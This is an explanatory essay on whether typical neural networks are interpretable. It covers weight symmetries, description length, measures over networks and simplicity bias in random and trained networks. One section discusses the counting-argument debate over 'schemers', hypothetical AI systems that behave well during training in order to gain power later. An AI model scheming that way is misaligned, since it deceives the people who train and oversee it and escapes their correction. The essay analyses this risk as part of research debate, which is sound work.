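# Whether Typical Neural Networks Are Interpretable

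## Neural networks, their weights and what is being asked

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph, and the output a guess at what the photograph shows. What the function does depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers design the network's structure, and an automatic procedure sets the weights. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them. Anyone with access to a network can print out all its weights, but, in the words of Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how the weights produce the network's behaviour.

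A network's architecture is its fixed wiring. It leaves the values of the weights open, so one architecture can produce an enormous number of different models, one for each full setting of the weights. Researchers have explained some models in detail and have failed to explain others. Explaining a particular model is a different problem from finding out how common explainable models are among all those an architecture allows.

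### Layers and architectures

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, in which each entry is the output of one unit, or neuron. To compute a unit's output, the computer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further weight, the bias, which does not depend on the input. It then applies an activation function to the sum. The most common choice for the inner layers is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. With ReLU, the whole network is a piecewise linear function, made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

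The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A layer's width is its number of units, and a network's depth is its number of layers.

The plainest architecture is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, work from a research group called the Alignment Research Center (ARC), use a version without biases. With two hidden layers it reads

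M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

where x is the input and each W is a square table of weights. If every layer has width n, each table holds n² weights. One size in their experiments, four hidden layers of width 256, therefore has 327,680 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Two other architectures come up later. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step, so its hidden layer keeps a record of the earlier items. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, processes the items in a sequence together and uses their content to compute how much each one should draw on the others.

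### Where the values come from

Nobody knows how to pick good weights for a large network in advance, so training starts from random ones, which is called random initialisation. A common method draws each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero. Wu and colleagues give the curve a variance of 2/n. Each unit adds up n products, so without the division by n, the numbers in a wide network would grow from layer to layer. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU setting negative values to zero.

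Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates how the network's error on some examples would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times with fresh examples. A language model makes trillions of word predictions during training, and each step uses a large batch of them. No one writes down a method for the task. The procedure selects weights because they give low error, regardless of whether a person could follow them.

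The random numbers used to set up and train a network come from a deterministic program that starts from a single number, the random seed. Running the same code with the same seed normally produces the same network, while changing the seed changes the starting weights and usually the final ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models published in January 2026, includes a recurrent network with 432 weights that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. It also includes further models with the same architecture and task, trained from five different seeds.

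### A network with eleven weights

A textbook provides an example small enough to print in full. In *Feedforward Neural Networks*, Poole and Mackworth build a network for the rule "if x then y else z", where x, y and z are each true (1) or false (0). The network has three inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with eleven weights, counting the biases. The output goes through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They first set the weights by hand, then use gradient descent to find weights from a random start.

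| | Weights set by hand | Weights set by training |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, h₁ | ReLU(x + y − 1) | ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74) |
| Second hidden unit, h₂ | ReLU(−x + z) | ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84) |
| Output | sigmoid(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5) | sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95) |

The hand-made version is easy to read. Its first unit is 1 when x and y are both true, its second is 1 when x is false and z is true, and either unit can bring the output close to 1. The trained version works just as well, with a worst-case error of about 1%, but Poole and Mackworth say it is difficult to explain why, even in this case. They add that different training runs can produce quite different weights, and that in practice training does not produce weights that are easy to explain.

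With some patience, the trained version can be explained too. The output has a bias of 4.95, which on its own means "true". The first hidden unit pulls the answer towards "false" except when x is false and z is true. The second is large only when x and y are both true, and then it outweighs the first. The two networks have the same architecture and give the same answers on all eight possible inputs, but they compute those answers differently. The hand-made network starts from "false" and switches to "true" only when a condition is met, while the trained one starts from "true", lowers the output in most cases and raises it again when x and y are both true.

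### Different weights, same function

Those two networks agree only after rounding, but some networks with different weights compute exactly the same function. Doubling all the incoming weights of the hand-made network's first hidden unit and halving its outgoing weight changes the unit to ReLU(2x + 2y − 2) and its weight in the output from 10 to 5, but the network's output stays the same for every input. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries across many architectures. In a hidden layer of 512 units, the size that Poole and Mackworth use to recognise handwritten digits, the number of possible orderings is more than 1,100 digits long, and every ordering gives the same function. Transformers have further symmetries in the weights that compute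 how much one item draws on another.

Reordering and rescaling account for all of the redundancy in some ReLU networks. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert prove this for architectures whose layers never get wider from one to the next. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose function no other setting of the weights reproduces, apart from reorderings and rescalings of the original. Other networks with the same architecture can have more redundancy. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

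Counting weight settings is therefore not the same as counting functions, and a statement about "most models" first needs a measure, which is a rule for how much each model contributes to the total.

### Features and circuits

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Researchers most often look for parts called features and circuits, terms that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) set out in a study of the image classifier InceptionV1.

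A feature is a quantity inside the network that tracks something recognisable in the input. It may be the output of one unit or a weighted combination of the outputs of several units in the same layer. For example, one family of units in InceptionV1 responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover every orientation.

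A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The curve units get much of their input from simpler curve units in an earlier layer, through five-by-five grids of weights. Olah and colleagues found that in the grid between two units with the same preferred orientation, the strong positive weights lay along the shape of the curve. The later unit responds when the earlier one detects pieces of curve in the right places. They tested this account by setting weights by hand to match it, and the result behaved much like the original. They also report many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

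Another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units are called polysemantic, and they make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that a network can represent more features than it has units, as long as each feature is rarely active. If this is right, researchers need to study combinations of units instead of single units, and they first have to find the right combinations. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

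### Description length

The mathematics of simplicity offers something more exact than features. In *Randomness and Mathematical Proof*, an article for Scientific American, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared two strings of twenty binary digits:

01010101010101010101

01101100110111100010

A fair coin is equally likely to produce either string, with a probability of about one in a million. But the first has an obvious pattern, while the second, which did come from coin tosses, has none. This means the first can be described more briefly. "Print 01 ten times" is enough, and a million repetitions would need hardly any more words. The shortest instruction for the second seems to be one that spells out the whole string. The length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object is the object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity.

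Few strings have short descriptions. There are only 1,022 binary programs of one to nine digits, and each can output at most one string. There are about a million twenty-digit binary strings, so fewer than one in a thousand has a program less than half its length. The exact figures depend on the programming language, but changing the language shifts every description length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the description length of every string. Compressing a file gives an upper bound on its description length, but cannot rule out a shorter description that nobody has found.

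The same applies to networks, because a function with finitely many possible inputs can also be written as a string. For "if x then y else z", listing the correct answers for the eight combinations of x, y and z in order, from 000 to 111, gives 01010011. There are 256 such strings, one for each possible true-or-false function of three inputs. A trained network thus has two description lengths, one for its weights and one for its function, and these can differ greatly. For example, the eleven trained weights in the table look like a jumble of decimals, but they carry out a rule that can be stated in six words.

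### Two kinds of sampling

Nobody can inspect all the models that an architecture allows, or run a large network on every possible input. Researchers take random samples in both cases, and the two kinds of sampling get confused. Sampling models means drawing many settings of the weights to see what kinds of network they produce. Sampling inputs, also known as Monte Carlo sampling, means running one fixed network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The average's error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs.

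Wu and colleagues warn against confusing an average over inputs with an average over the choice of weights. In their random networks, the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so we know without calculation that the output averaged over all choices of weights is exactly zero. But any one of these networks has its own average output over random inputs, which is generally not zero and takes real work to find. We may therefore learn very little about a particular network from a fact about the whole collection.

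### Two open terms

The question of whether typical neural networks are interpretable asks whether someone could explain the weights of nearly all the models that an architecture can realise. Neither "typical" nor "interpretable" has a settled meaning here, and two of the sources above use them differently. Poole and Mackworth hold that easily explained weights do not arise in practice. Olah and colleagues write that thousands of hours of study led them to believe that understandable neurons, or understandable combinations of neurons, are "the typical case". Both statements concern trained networks, and a random draw from all possible weights might fit neither description. The statements barely conflict, because they apply different tests of interpretability. Poole and Mackworth's test is whether a reader can easily explain the weights, whereas Olah and colleagues accept an account of one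 neuron at a time, even if it takes long to find and leaves many small weights unexplained. The eleven trained weights in the table fail the first test and arguably pass the second.

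## What counts as a typical network

A claim about "most networks" can be true under one measure and false under another. Four measures matter here, and they are easiest to compare on networks that compute Boolean functions, which have true-or-false inputs and a single true-or-false output. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. A function assigns true or false to each combination, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. There are 16 functions of two inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of seven.

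### Four measures

The simplest measure counts every Boolean function of n inputs once, so each has a share of 1/2^(2ⁿ). A function counts the same whether a billion settings of the weights produce it or none do. One can also restrict the count to functions that a given architecture can represent. This measure suits questions about functions themselves, such as how many have a short description.

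A second measure draws the weights at random, usually from the distribution that engineers use for initialisation. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) defines P(f) as the probability that such a draw produces the function f, so a function that many settings produce counts for more. P(f) describes what an architecture tends to compute before any training. It still depends on which distribution is chosen. There is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, so someone has to pick a bell curve or a bounded range. Counting every setting that a computer can store would not avoid the choice, because about half of all standard 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1.

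Predicting what training will produce requires a third measure, the distribution of trained networks over random seeds, with the architecture, data and training procedure held fixed. ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number, trained from five different seeds, are a tiny sample from such a distribution. Changing the data or the length of training gives a different distribution, so a network can be typical only for a particular architecture, dataset and training procedure.

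The fourth candidate is the set of all networks that fit the data well, however they are found. (If the cut-off is a small margin below the best accuracy in the class, this is a Rashomon set.) Asking whether most of these networks are interpretable requires a measure over them, though asking whether any of them is does not. A natural one comes from drawing random weights and discarding every draw that fits badly. If the fit must be perfect, the share of a function f is then P(f) divided by the total P of all functions that match the data.

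Training might reach some of these well-fitting networks much more often than others, so the last two measures may differ. Mingard and colleagues argue that the two are close, because gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing random weights until some fit the data. They offer some experimental evidence, but the approximation could fail for a particular network.

### Most functions have no short description

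If every function counts once, nearly all of them are complicated. The proof applies the earlier count of short programs for twenty-digit strings to the list of a function's answers. The number of binary descriptions shorter than k digits, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1.

Each description specifies at most one function, so fewer than 2^k functions have a description shorter than k bits. With seven inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ functions, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of them have a description shorter than 100 bits. That is less than one in 2²⁸, or about one in 268 million. Listing a function's answers in full takes 128 bits, so almost none of these functions has a description more than 28 bits shorter than its full list of answers.

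The proof applies to descriptions in any form, including computer programs, English sentences and diagrams, as long as they can be encoded in binary and each one determines all 128 answers. A cleverer notation changes which functions get short descriptions, but it cannot increase the number of short descriptions.

Accepting explanations that are only roughly right shortens the descriptions, but most functions still have no short one. Suppose a description may get up to 12 of the 128 answers wrong, which is nearly a tenth. It then covers every function that differs from its own in at most 12 places, or about 2^54.6 functions. Together, all descriptions of under 45 bits still cover fewer than one function in 2^28.

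Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) uses a counting argument to show that most functions need large switching circuits. A Boolean circuit consists of gates that compute AND, OR or NOT, and its size is the number of gates. In the version of Shannon's result in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004), nearly all functions of n inputs need at least about 2ⁿ/n gates, up to a correction that becomes negligible relative to 2ⁿ/n as n grows.

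An example with 20 inputs shows the idea of the proof. In a circuit of 30,000 gates, each gate can perform one of three operations, and each of its two inputs can come from at most 30,020 sources, so there are fewer than 2^31.4 choices per gate. That makes fewer than 2^942,000 such circuits, but there are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs, so fewer than one function in 2^100,000 has a circuit that small. Beame and Sabharwal also cite a 1965 result by Lupanov that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for any function of n inputs, which means a typical function needs nearly as many gates as the worst one.

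These proofs show that hard functions are common but do not identify any of them, and proving that a particular function is hard is much more difficult. Umans's *Circuit Lower Bounds* gives 4.5n gates as the best lower bound known at the time for a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For 20 inputs that is 90 gates, while almost every function needs tens of thousands.

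The same counting argument applies to neural networks. An architecture with p weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32p) settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. It would need about 4 × 10²⁸ weights to compute even half of the possible ways to sort black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels into two groups. That is roughly ten thousand trillion times as many weights as there are in a network with a few trillion.

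### One neuron with two inputs

A single neuron is small enough to work out the measures exactly. Let its inputs x₁ and x₂ be +1 for true and −1 for false. The neuron outputs true if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and false otherwise. Draw the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The four combinations of inputs give four sums:

b + w₁ + w₂,  b + w₁ − w₂,  b − w₁ + w₂,  b − w₁ − w₂.

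Their signs determine which of the 16 functions the neuron computes.

The two impossible functions are XOR and its negation. XOR is true when exactly one input is true, so it needs the two middle sums to be positive and the two outer sums to be negative. But each pair adds up to 2b, which cannot be both positive and negative. The same reasoning rules out the negation.

We can find the probabilities of the other 14 by treating (w₁, w₂, b) as a point in three-dimensional space. For three independent bell curves of equal width, the probability density depends only on w₁² + w₂² + b², the squared distance from the origin, so every direction is equally likely. The distance doesn't matter, because multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor changes none of the signs. A function's probability is therefore the fraction of a sphere around the origin that its directions cover.

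Each of the four sums is zero on a plane through the origin. The planes are perpendicular to the four long diagonals of a cube, and they cut the sphere into 14 regions, eight three-sided and six four-sided. These regions are the faces of a cuboctahedron projected outwards onto the sphere. A cuboctahedron is the solid left after slicing the corners off a cube through the midpoints of its edges.

The six four-sided regions are centred on the axes. Around the direction (0, 0, 1), the bias dominates and the neuron always outputs true. Around (1, 0, 0), it outputs x₁. These six regions belong to the functions that ignore at least one input: always true, always false, x₁, x₂ and the negations of x₁ and x₂. Around (1, 1, 1), the sum is positive unless both inputs are false, so the neuron computes OR. The eight three-sided regions belong to AND and OR, with neither, one or both of the inputs negated.

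Any two of the planes meet at an angle of θ = arccos(1/3), or about 70.5°. That is the angle at each corner of a three-sided region, and the corners of the four-sided regions have the remaining π − θ. On a sphere of radius 1, the area of a triangle is the sum of its angles minus π, and for a four-sided figure one subtracts 2π. So the areas are

three-sided: 3θ − π ≈ 0.551

four-sided: 4(π − θ) − 2π ≈ 1.359.

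Dividing by the area of the whole sphere, 4π, gives the probabilities.

| Functions | Number | Share of each, functions counted once | Share of each, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore at least one input | 6 | 6.25% | 10.8% |
| AND/OR type | 8 | 6.25% | 4.4% |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 6.25% | 0 |

Most of the 16 functions of two inputs depend on both, but about 65% of random neurons compute a function that ignores at least one. So a typical function uses both inputs if we count each function once, but not if we weight functions by how often random neurons compute them.

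The figures also depend on the width of the bell curves. Without a bias, only x₁, x₂ and their negations can occur, each with 25% probability. If the bias comes from a much wider curve than the weights, it determines almost every output, and the two constant functions approach 50% each. Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern in neurons with seven inputs. With inputs of ±1 and no bias, every neuron returned true for exactly half of the input combinations, and when the bias varied widely, the constant functions dominated.

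Suppose the data require the neuron to output true when both inputs are true and false when both are false. Four functions fit: x₁, x₂, AND and OR. Their probabilities under random weights add up to 30.4%, and dividing each by this total gives that function's share among neurons that fit the data.

We calculate the result of training separately. Gradient descent needs a smooth output, so during training we replace the threshold with a sigmoid and use the standard error measure for yes-or-no answers. Each example then raises w₁ and w₂ by equal amounts, so the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its random starting value. The two examples pull the bias in opposite directions, with a net movement towards zero. On the two combinations missing from the data, the sums are b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂). Once the bias is smaller in magnitude than the difference, these sums have opposite signs, and the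 neuron computes whichever of x₁ and x₂ started with the larger weight. After enough small steps, the neuron almost never computes AND or OR.

| Function that fits the data | Functions counted once | Random weights that fit | Trained, over random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 25% | 35.6% | 50% |
| x₂ | 25% | 35.6% | 50% |
| AND | 25% | 14.4% | 0 |
| OR | 25% | 14.4% | 0 |

In this example, training favours the same functions as random weights do, but much more strongly. Nothing guarantees such agreement in larger networks.

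### Where the counting argument stops

The step from "most functions have no short description" to "most networks compute such functions" requires that networks can realise all functions and are spread evenly across them. Mingard and colleagues describe an even spread as the naive starting assumption about P(f), and it fails in several ways.

Small architectures cannot compute most functions. Mingard and colleagues cite a known bound, by which a single threshold neuron with n inputs can compute at most 2^(n²) functions. For seven inputs, that is at most 2⁴⁹ of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. One hidden layer of 64 ReLU units can compute all 2¹²⁸, but the number of units in this construction doubles with every additional input. For the ten-by-ten images, a network with a million 32-bit weights can compute only functions that can be described in about 32 million bits, enough to list the weights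 and include a short program for running the network. A full table of answers would take about 10³⁰ bits. Every function such a network can compute is therefore far more compressible than a typical function, though nobody could read and understand a 32-million-bit description.

Random weights do not produce the remaining functions with equal probability, as the single neuron shows. In many larger networks, they are more likely to produce functions with short descriptions, a tendency called simplicity bias. But Mingard and colleagues discuss work by Yang and Salman, who found settings in which P(f) looks uniform. They trace the effect to initial weights with high variance, which put the network in a chaotic regime where similar inputs lead to unrelated outputs. This can occur with some smooth activation functions, but probably not with ReLU. For networks in this regime, the counting argument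 would also apply to random weights.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give useless answers for the remaining pairs. If training picked evenly among them, the network would have had essentially no chance of learning to add, yet it did well on pairs it had not been trained on.

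Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that the architecture can represent the useless functions. The experiment rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training data. The resulting networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of network scored 98.5% after ordinary training. The bad networks also had weights close to those of the normally trained one. As far as anyone can tell, there are many such networks, and ordinary training avoids them.

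This is strong evidence against using function counts to predict trained networks, but weaker evidence about interpretability, because a network can give the right answers on new examples and still have weights nobody can understand.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Belrose and Pope were writing about the goals of future AI systems. They were disputing an argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had examined in a report on "schemers", systems that behave well during training as a way of gaining power later. According to this argument, a great many goals could motivate scheming, while a model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so training should be expected to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will memorise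 their training examples and learn nothing general.

Carlsmith also had doubts about the argument. He calls this version the "strict" counting argument and observes that its last step treats training as a uniform draw from individual models. In a hypothetical example, schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps make up for the imbalance, and a large training run has far more than a hundred steps. He puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously but do not determine how likely it is. He adds in a footnote that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so "counting" them requires a measure.

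Belrose and Pope argue that the hazy version also fails, because both versions rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. The results of applying this rule depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die has six faces, but it can also have any orientation in space, and a uniform distribution over orientations would imply that dice regularly come to rest on their corners.

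*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a puzzle by Bertrand to make the same point. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. It has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if a random point is chosen along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle.

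Some critics replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted only a bad way of counting. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that the essay rests on a basic mathematical mistake. He argued that one should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions, because simple functions can be implemented in more ways. If programs are exactly 20 bits long and the machine ignores whatever follows the end of the instructions, a function that needs 8 bits leaves 12 free and so has 4,096 programs, while a function that needs all 20 has only one. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions and does not predict that networks will memorise. Some weights in neural networks are similarly free, such as the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.

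Weighting possibilities by simplicity repairs the failed prediction, but the conclusion now depends on the measure. Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities still adds once they are weighted this way. For example, most guesses about the bias of a coin are wrong, yet after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses one can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. The reply was that any such argument needs a measure, and that schemer-like or otherwise unwanted goals outweigh the wanted ones under every reasonable measure. That is a much stronger claim than the original count, and nobody in the exchange proved it for the weights of a real network.

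Carlsmith defended a modest role for counting possibilities when there is little other evidence. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate at one of them, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible first guess, though evidence about Bob's tastes could quickly overturn it. Researchers can train networks and look at the results, so a count of possible functions should carry little weight in judging how interpretable trained networks are.

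A commenter on the 2026 essay proposed counting over weights, arguing that of all the settings of an enormous transformer that would yield a superintelligent system, only a vanishingly small fraction would yield a friendly one. The essay's author agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point, but replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs.

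## Why networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions

Random weights tend to produce functions with short descriptions. This simplicity bias appears even in a single neuron with two inputs, and it can be much stronger in larger networks.

### A ceiling on the probability of complicated functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, build on a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for many kinds of maps from inputs to outputs. Here the map takes a setting of the weights to the function that the network computes. If random weights produce the function f with probability P(f), then

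P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an approximate description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture and the distribution of the weights but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability that the function can have.

The reasoning behind the bound is short. Suppose someone lists every function that the network can compute, from the most probable to the least. At most 1/P(f) functions can be at least as probable as f, because all the probabilities add up to 1. So f's position in the list is a number no larger than 1/P(f), which takes about log₂(1/P(f)) binary digits to write down. This position picks out f for anyone who also has a description of the architecture and the weight distribution. If that fixed part has length c, then

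K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

and rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). For example, a function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs only about ten bits beyond the fixed part. The constants a and b are there because no program can compute the true description length, so researchers have to use an approximation.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function's probability can be far below it. XOR, for example, has a very short description, but a single neuron never computes it. The bound also doesn't prove that there is any bias. If random weights produced all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs equally often, each function would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and all would satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that a map need not be biased, though any bias it has will follow the bound.

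The fixed part is also a problem for small networks. A function of seven inputs takes only about 128 bits to write out, and a program that specifies the architecture could easily be longer than that, which would put the ceiling above 1. The argument is stronger for functions with more inputs, because each additional input doubles the list of answers but barely lengthens the description of the architecture. For seven inputs, the evidence has to come from experiments.

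### Ten billion random networks

In their main experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven true-or-false inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, one output and about 2,000 weights. This network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of its inputs. They drew between ten million and ten billion settings of the weights, using several normal distributions and bounded ranges, and recorded each network's outputs for all 128 input combinations as a string.

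The same functions came up repeatedly in ten billion draws of random weights. If all functions were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly have produced ten billion different ones. When the functions are ranked by frequency, the one at rank r has a probability close to 1/(88.7r), a pattern known as Zipf's law. The most common function would then account for about 1.1% of draws. The choice of weight distribution had little effect on this pattern.

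If the pattern holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Roughly 30 of those are extrapolated from the fitted curve, because ten billion draws give almost no information about probabilities far below one in ten billion.

The experimenters measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits a string into chunks that have not occurred before. A repetitive string splits into few chunks and gets a low score. Every function with a high probability had a low score. The measure is imperfect because the score depends on the order of the inputs, and because a string like the binary digits of π gets a high score even though a short program can print it. But other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

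A test on a larger network also suggested that random weights tend to produce simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues gave 1,000 small photographs to a four-layer image-recognition network and drew its weights at random 250 times. With each draw, the network sorted the photographs into two groups. Groupings that they estimated to be more probable had fewer photographs close to the boundary between the groups.

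### Order and chaos

There are roughly 2^K functions with a description length of K bits, so complicated functions far outnumber simple ones, and only a very strong bias towards simple functions can offset this. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that in some networks the bias almost exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions. The probability P(f) of drawing a particular function falls roughly as 2^(−K) while the number of functions grows as 2^K, so each level of complexity is drawn about equally often.

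This limits how simple a typical random network can be. Under the Zipf curve above, the 2⁶⁴ most common functions account for about half of all draws. Fewer than 2⁶⁴ functions have descriptions shorter than 64 bits, so at most about half of random networks can compute one of them. The rest compute functions that take at least 64 bits to describe, half as many as the full list of answers. The bias toward simple functions is still enormous, because if all functions were equally likely, fewer than one draw in 2⁶⁴ would have a description shorter than 64 bits.

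Mingard and colleagues could vary the strength of the bias toward simple functions by using tanh, an activation function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights are small, the network is in its ordered phase, and similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. When the weights are large, most units output values near −1 or 1, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This is the chaotic phase described earlier. The scale of the weights matters much less in ReLU networks. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases multiplies the output by a positive constant, so a positive output stays positive.

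They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer tanh network with seven inputs, at several weight scales. At a scale of 1, functions of every level of complexity came up about equally often. At a scale of 8, deep in the chaotic phase, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Most draws still gave complicated functions, because these outnumber the simple ones by an even larger factor.

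The difference persisted after training. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the chaotic networks did significantly worse and usually learned functions more complicated than the target. When the target was very complicated, both kinds did badly.

### Architectures without the bias

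In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to many architectures. They gave each network random weights, ran it on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and treated its outputs as a greyscale picture. They then measured how rapidly the picture varied and how well it compressed. Nearly all of the ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

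Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread, kept it low. Multiplying internal signals together raised it. Transformers use all three, so the researchers tested the net effect by generating 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with fresh random weights each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and replacing the activation function with tanh or sine made them more complex.

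Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward slowly varying functions. Its weights directly set the strengths of waves of different frequencies, and with random weights its output looks like white noise. This architecture is easy to describe, so it shows that a simple map from weights to functions does not guarantee simplicity bias. Gradient descent can train the network, but they call it practically useless because it has no bias to guide its output on new inputs.

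A preference for simple functions is also not always helpful. In a task based on remainders after division, the correct answer alternates as a sum increases. The ReLU network learned only the version where the answer alternates most slowly. On the faster versions, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations succeeded on these versions once their signals had the right scale.

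### Fewer creases than the maximum

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, so another way to measure its complexity is to count the pieces, or linear regions. A fold shows how quickly they can multiply. On inputs from 0 to 1, let

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output through g again gives two peaks, a third pass gives four, and each further pass doubles the number. Using a construction of this kind by Telgarsky, a network of 3n + 4 units can produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. With 64 units, that is more than a million teeth.

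Sawtooth networks are fragile. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a sawtooth network's weights destroyed most of its teeth. Each layer doubles the errors from the layer before. Once a layer's output no longer crosses the next layer's crease, the next layer adds no new folds.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units and to the segment's length, although the maximum can grow exponentially with depth. They explain that under ordinary random weights, a unit's input does not swing up and down often enough to cross its threshold many times, so each unit adds only a few creases.

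They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 95–98% accuracy and counted the regions along lines through the space of images. The count started close to the number of units, dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. So by this measure, the trained networks remained close to random ones.

The result for lines is stronger than the one for whole images. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of this field, also reports Hanin and Rolnick's later bound for inputs with many dimensions. For a network with N units and at least N input dimensions, this bound grows as 2^N, so it is no lower than the absolute maximum.

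The digit images have 784 pixels, so a network with three hidden layers of 64 units (192 units in total) falls into this category. Such a network may have few creases along any one line and still divide the full space of images into an extremely large number of regions.

### Whether training follows volume

Simplicity bias in random networks matters for trained ones only if training preserves it. According to the volume hypothesis, it largely does: among weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data have far more volume (probability under the distribution of random weights) than those that don't, so gradient descent is likely to find one of them.

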